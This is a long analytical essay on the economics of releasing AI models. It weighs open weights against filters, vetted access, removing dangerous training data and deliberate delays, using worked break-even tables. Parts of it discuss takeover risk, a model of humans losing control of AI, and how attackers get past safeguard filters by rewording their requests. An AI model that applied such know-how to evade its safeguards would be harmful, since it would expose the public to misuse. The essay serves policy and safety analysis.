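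Acting on the takeover argument would also expose people to a risk they have not agreed to. Greenblatt calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for such releases. He only advises people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against them. He expects open weights to become harmful overall once models make AI research about 1.5 times faster, can copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly speed up the design of new biological weapons.

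### Which assumptions change the answer

| Study | Decision | Gain | Harm or cost | Value of life | Treatment of the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on growth | Adopt AI that raises growth to 10% | Wealth, perhaps longer lives | One-time chance of extinction | Six years of consumption per year of life | Counts future people at a discount | Accept a risk of up to 35%, 4.9% or 1.9%, or far more if lives lengthen |
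| Jones, on safety | Spend on AI safety | Up to half of a 1% extinction risk removed | Lower consumption | $10 million | Counts only people alive today | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year, but nothing in a third of simulations |
| Shulman and Thornley | Fund precautions | 0.1 points less risk of 5 billion deaths | $400 billion | $7 million | 7% discount rate | Benefits of $646 billion |
| Clancy | Continue science for a year | 0.25% more income, 0.19 years of life | Dangerous period starts a year earlier | Two years of income per year of life | 2% a year, with extinction separate | Worthwhile below 0.13% to 0.15% added deaths a year |
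| Greenblatt | Publish weights that help amateurs make biological weapons | Wider use, perhaps less risk of takeover | 100,000 deaths a year | $1 million to $10 million | Later takeover risk decides | Harmful unless GDP rises by 0.1% to 1% or takeover risk falls |

When the gains and losses are both mostly lives, the value placed on life affects the result less than the differences in the table suggest. Clancy values a year of life at two years' income and Jones at six years' consumption. Using six in the parent's calculation lowers the break-even danger only from 0.19% to 0.15%, because most of the gain from science also comes from longer lives. Greenblatt compares deaths with GDP, so a value of life ten times as high makes the required gain ten times as large.

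The choice of which other effects to include changes the results most. Adding longer lives to Jones's model multiplies the acceptable risk by 14 if η is 3. Adding extinction to Clancy's model can turn a clear benefit into a loss, while adding the risk of takeover to Greenblatt's can turn a loss into a benefit. As with unforeseen discoveries and misuse, an analyst who counts distant effects on one side of the calculation should also count them on the other.

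### Using the models to find a break-even value

Clancy describes these models as "more like thought experiments" than models of physical systems, and Jones does not claim to say whether society should stop AI. Both are more convincing about what would have to be true for a choice to be right than about which choice is right. An analyst can work out what would have to be true with a *break-even analysis*. The analyst picks the most uncertain quantity, fixes the others, finds the value at which gains equal losses, and compares it with the available estimates.

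Suppose a biology model would bring gains of $50 billion a year. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, releasing it breaks even at about 3,500 added deaths a year. Dividing 3,500 by the average death toll of an epidemic gives the largest increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that the gains would justify. The three death tolls below are the averages for power laws with exponents of about 1.5, 0.85 and 0.5.

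| Average deaths per epidemic | Break-even increase in yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 299,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 2.5 million | 0.14 points |
| 28 million | 0.012 points |

The biology forecasts for AI without strong safeguards imply increases of 0.4 to 1.2 points. If the average death toll is 2.5 million, these increases are three to nine times the break-even value, so the release would do more harm than good. With safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected an increase of only 0.1 points, which would be just acceptable. Nearly all the forecast increases would be acceptable with a death toll of 299,000, and none would be with 28 million. Most of these forecasts compare capable AI with little or no AI help, so the increase from one more release could be much smaller.

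Comparing estimates with a break-even value is most useful when all credible estimates fall on the same side of it. Clancy does not need to know whether biotechnology will add 170,000 deaths a year or 3 million, because both are below the break-even value. When the estimates fall on both sides, as they do for extinction, the analyst at least knows which disagreement to investigate. In that case, better evidence on how deadly an engineered epidemic could be might change the decision, while a more exact value for a statistical life probably would not.

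## Filters, vetted access and delay compared with full release

A developer can usually choose an option between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model. It can host the model behind a filter, admit only vetted users, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or delay release. Compared with full release, each option avoids some harm and gives up some gains, so an analyst can compare them by the harm each avoids per dollar of gains lost.

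The table starts from the earlier example in which full release brings gains of $50 billion a year and expected harm of $100 billion. The figures for the other options are invented.

| Option | Gains | Expected harm | Net effect | Harm avoided per $1 of gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | $50 billion | $100 billion | −$50 billion | – |
| Publish weights trained without dangerous material | $46 billion | $60 billion | −$14 billion | $10 |
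| Host the model behind a filter | $45 billion | $20 billion | +$25 billion | $16 |
| Filter, with exemptions for vetted users | $48 billion | $21 billion | +$27 billion | $39.50 |
| Admit vetted users only | $10 billion | $2 billion | +$8 billion | $2.45 |
| Withhold the model | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 |

Every alternative beats full release, but comparing them only with full release makes the strictest options look better than they are. A developer that already has a filter could avoid another $20 billion of harm by withholding the model, but would lose $45 billion of gains, so each dollar lost would avoid only 44 cents of harm. A precaution can also have a high ratio of harm avoided to cost but little overall effect. One that costs $10 million and avoids $1 billion of harm has a ratio of 100, yet leaves society almost as badly off as full release. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing which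 precaution to add first, and the net effect for deciding when to stop adding them.

### What a filter blocks

When malicious requests are very rare, even a good filter blocks mostly legitimate ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but also blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks about 500 legitimate ones and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones, or about 526 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

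The filter is worth having if stopping one malicious request avoids more harm than those 526 mistakes cause. The break-even harm is

h = c × f × (1 − b) / (t × b)

where c is the cost of wrongly blocking one legitimate request, f is the share of legitimate requests blocked, t is the share of malicious requests caught, and b is the share of all requests that are malicious. If a blocked biologist loses 15 minutes, at $80 an hour, c is $20 and the break-even harm is about $10,500. If a fallback model answers almost as well, c might be $1 and the break-even harm $526.

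To compare this with the actual harm, the analyst divides the total expected harm by the number of malicious requests. In the biology example above, the expected harm from a slightly better model was $44 billion a year. If users send 100 billion requests a year, a million of them are malicious, and each causes $44,000 of expected harm on average. Most would lead to nothing, and a handful would account for nearly all the harm. At $44,000 per malicious request, the filter is worthwhile if a mistaken block costs less than about $84.

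| Malicious requests | Share caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate blocked per malicious stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 526 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.5% | 505 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.075% | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 5 |

A filter's ratio improves a great deal when it makes fewer mistakes, but barely improves when it catches more malicious requests. The third row has 85% fewer mistakes than the first, the same reduction Anthropic reported for blocked biology requests in August. A narrower filter will usually also miss more malicious requests. If each mistake costs $20 and each malicious request does $44,000 of harm, narrowing the filter is still worthwhile as long as it catches at least 76% of malicious requests. The last row shows the advantage of applying a filter only to subjects where malicious requests are more common.

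A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests can stop more or less than 95% of attackers, depending on how many answers they need and how many tries they get. If the filter's errors are independent, someone who needs a single answer and rewords the question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it, while someone who needs ten different answers and gets one try at each has almost no chance of getting them all. Developers can lower both chances by suspending accounts that keep triggering the filter.

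### Who pays for the mistakes

Anthropic's 85% is a relative reduction, so it does not give the false-positive rate used in the formula. An average rate would also hide which users are blocked. If one profession sends 0.5% of all legitimate requests and the filter blocks all of them and no others, the false-positive rate is only 0.5%, but that profession cannot use the model at all. Virologists and toxicologists, whose work the filter still blocks, are close to that position.

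Even so, the block may be justified. In the earlier invented example, a narrower biology filter was worth $480 million a year, including the wider returns to research. At the official value of a life, a block with that annual cost breaks even if it prevents 34 expected deaths a year. Most of the biology forecasts for AI without strong safeguards are of thousands of added deaths. The block would be much harder to justify if it also delayed an important drug. At the same value per life, a one-year delay to a drug that saves 5,000 lives a year would cost about $71 billion.

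Developers do not seem to have published a comparable figure for security researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release of Mythos-level hacking skills. A tester hired to break into a bank's network asks a model the same questions as a thief, so a filter based only on the questions cannot block the thief without also blocking the tester.

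### Checking people instead of requests

Vetting can help a developer tell security testers from thieves, because it can ask applicants who they are and who hired them. The programmes below differ in whom they admit and how quickly they have grown.

| Programme | Who can get in | Pace | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Makers of important software and infrastructure suppliers that meet its security requirements | About 50 organisations in April 2026, about 150 more in June | Most small organisations and most countries |
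| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations with specific defensive tasks | Anthropic planned in June to expand it | Anyone without such a task |
| Anthropic's life-science programme | Life scientists, under an arrangement with the US government | First participants enrolled | Biologists still waiting, who have the filtered model |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for biodefence | Vetted developers and US government partners | Opened in May 2026 | Biologists working on other problems |

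Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, Project Glasswing had reached one in 1,000 of them by June. At 150 new members every eight weeks, reaching the rest would take about 200 years. Reviewing each applicant can protect the most important software, but it cannot replace general access. The company hopes to reach many more organisations through the verification programme, which limits them to particular tasks. It also offers a scanning product based on its public models and, on request, gives trusted security teams the search tools it built for Glasswing.

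Checking credentials does not reveal intent. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) describes cases in which the users had the training that a vetting programme would look for. But requiring credentials limits the number of people who could misuse a model. In Righetti's biology model, unrestricted access to capable AI adds about 49 successful releases of a virus per 1,000 years. If every biology PhD had access and nobody else did, it would add about six. Checking degrees alone would therefore avoid about 87% of the added risk, provided that nobody shared or stole an account. Many of the people best able to use the model to develop new medicines would still have access.

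Vetting is hardest on small organisations because applying costs roughly the same for everyone. If meeting the security requirements takes $20,000 of staff time, a company that expects to gain $1 million will apply, but a clinic that expects to gain $15,000 will not. Organisations in poorer countries may also lack the documents or contacts that a US developer knows how to check. A hospital that no programme admits can still be attacked by anyone who gets an equivalent model elsewhere.

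Adding up gains in dollars understates the welfare lost when vetted access excludes people in poor countries. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American gains ten times as much wellbeing from an extra dollar. A programme that admits only companies from rich countries could therefore raise wellbeing less than an alternative with a smaller dollar total.

A small firm may gain more from cheap hosted access to a model than from free weights, because the hardware to run the model can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors to run DeepSeek's V3 model cost at least $256,000, while DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million tokens of output. However, open weights also let other companies host the model and compete on price. Hosted services can identify users and limit how much each one does, which makes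 lighter vetting possible.

A developer could also let a national cybersecurity agency or a hospital association apply once and check software for all its members. The members would get the list of flaws without needing access to the model. If there are more qualified applicants than places, a lottery would be fairer than choosing the best-known applicants, and would create the random comparison groups that researchers need to measure what access is worth.

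### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls the model. For open weights, the main alternative is to remove dangerous material before training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

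Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code chosen by the model.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
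| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The scores for K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a model that solves four in five of these tasks would still be very useful to an attacker. But they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. If attackers could already download a model that scores 85.7%, one that scores 81% adds little on this measure, while one that scores 90.5% might have added a good deal. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit on marginal risk is open to the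 ratchet problem, because the frontier moves with every release and Moonshot can follow it upwards.

The lost benefit is harder to measure. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model can evidently program very well without training on hacking, but K3.1 Pro might have scored higher with it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and the cuts make K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they would need the version without the cuts to measure what difference the cuts made.

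Research on biology has had much stronger results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered biological-threat material out of the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. The filtered models did no better than chance on passage-completion questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably suffer. The researchers also compared filtering with *circuit-breaking*, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful material. Circuit-breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on passage completion. Filtering also held up better on average against one kind of automatically generated prompt designed to defeat safeguards.

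Several differences could explain why Moonshot achieved less. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Dangerous biology is also a fairly separate body of knowledge, while hacking draws on the programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. The biology researchers also tested their models' knowledge, whereas Moonshot tested what its model could do. A model that fails a knowledge test may still be able to help a user who gives it the missing papers.

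Removing data also takes the ability away from everyone, including vaccine developers. For open-weight models, that loss may still be small. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology data would at least halve a risk of 100,000 deaths a year. Even at his lowest value of $1 million per life, that is worth at least $50 billion a year. Keeping the data would be justified only if the virology skills of open models were worth more than that. A developer could publish the filtered version for general use and host the full one for vetted biologists.

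### Waiting in order to learn

A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous can also postpone the decision. *Option value* is what the developer gains by putting off an irreversible choice until it knows more. Suppose that release brings gains of 10 in each of two periods, with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss of 150.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
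|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, find out, release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −5 |
| Never release | – | 0 |

Releasing now has positive value, but waiting is worth 4 more. By waiting, the developer gives up 10 in the first period, and another 1 on average in the second because it will not release a dangerous model. It also avoids an expected loss of 15. If the developer learns nothing while waiting, it only loses the first period's gains, and after that it would do better never to release the model.

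Tests will not catch every dangerous model. If they catch a share q of them and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 9 − 14 × (1 − q). This exceeds 5 only if q is above 71%. A developer that expects its tests to miss a third of dangerous models should therefore release now or look for better tests. Waiting also achieves less if a rival will soon release an equivalent model.

Some dangers become visible only when people use a model. In such cases, a developer can start with a small share of users. If a tenth of users get access in the first period, the gain is 1, and if harm is proportional to use, the expected loss is 1.5. If this is enough to reveal the danger, the second period is worth 9 as before, and the total is 8.5. That is nearly as good as learning about the danger without any loss, and much better than releasing to everyone at once. This approach requires the developer to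 host the model during the trial.

Economists have studied the same problem for whole technologies, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises several of their results. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and adoption is gradual. Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn from adoption itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning and derive a speed limit that adapts to what a firm learns. The choice in the example above also depends on how the developer learns about the danger. The developer should wait if the danger will become clear with time alone, but if it will become clear only through use, the developer should release to just enough people to find out.

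Gradual release protects less well against rare attackers. If the first tenth of users includes someone who could cause the whole loss of 150 whenever the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 15 instead of 1.5, and the total falls from 8.5 to −5. A small first group limits harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of users. For an engineered epidemic, who is in the group matters more than its size, so the developer should choose the first users by vetting them.

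### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work that includes alignment.

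*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates from its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold.

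Delaying every new model has more effect than delaying one. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Predicted delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
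| 14-day wait for every model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all office work |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. These delays are shorter than one might expect because developers' researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

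Delay alone is worth little. If a capability causes expected harm of $100 billion a year, delaying it by three days avoids about $0.8 billion. If the next model would bring gains of $50 billion a year and customers get it six weeks late, they lose about $5.8 billion. For the delay to break even, Anthropic would have to use the time to improve security and alignment enough to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about half a percentage point. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether six weeks is enough.

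The right length of delay depends on how quickly people can learn to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so this would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to help negotiate one.

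Gan built a model to test whether a developer could become safer without slowing down. In it, a laboratory divides its computing power between more capable models, safety research and customers, over an 18-month period that could end with humans losing control of AI. Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. A starting 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, a starting 25% chance falls to 14%, and no capability is delayed. Slowing research as well improves these results by less than a percentage point. Gan based the starting risks and the effect of safety research on judgement, so the percentages are not forecasts. If computing power built for training cannot easily serve customers afterwards, customers gain less from finishing sooner, and slowing research to make room for safety work sacrifices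 less than cutting customer services.
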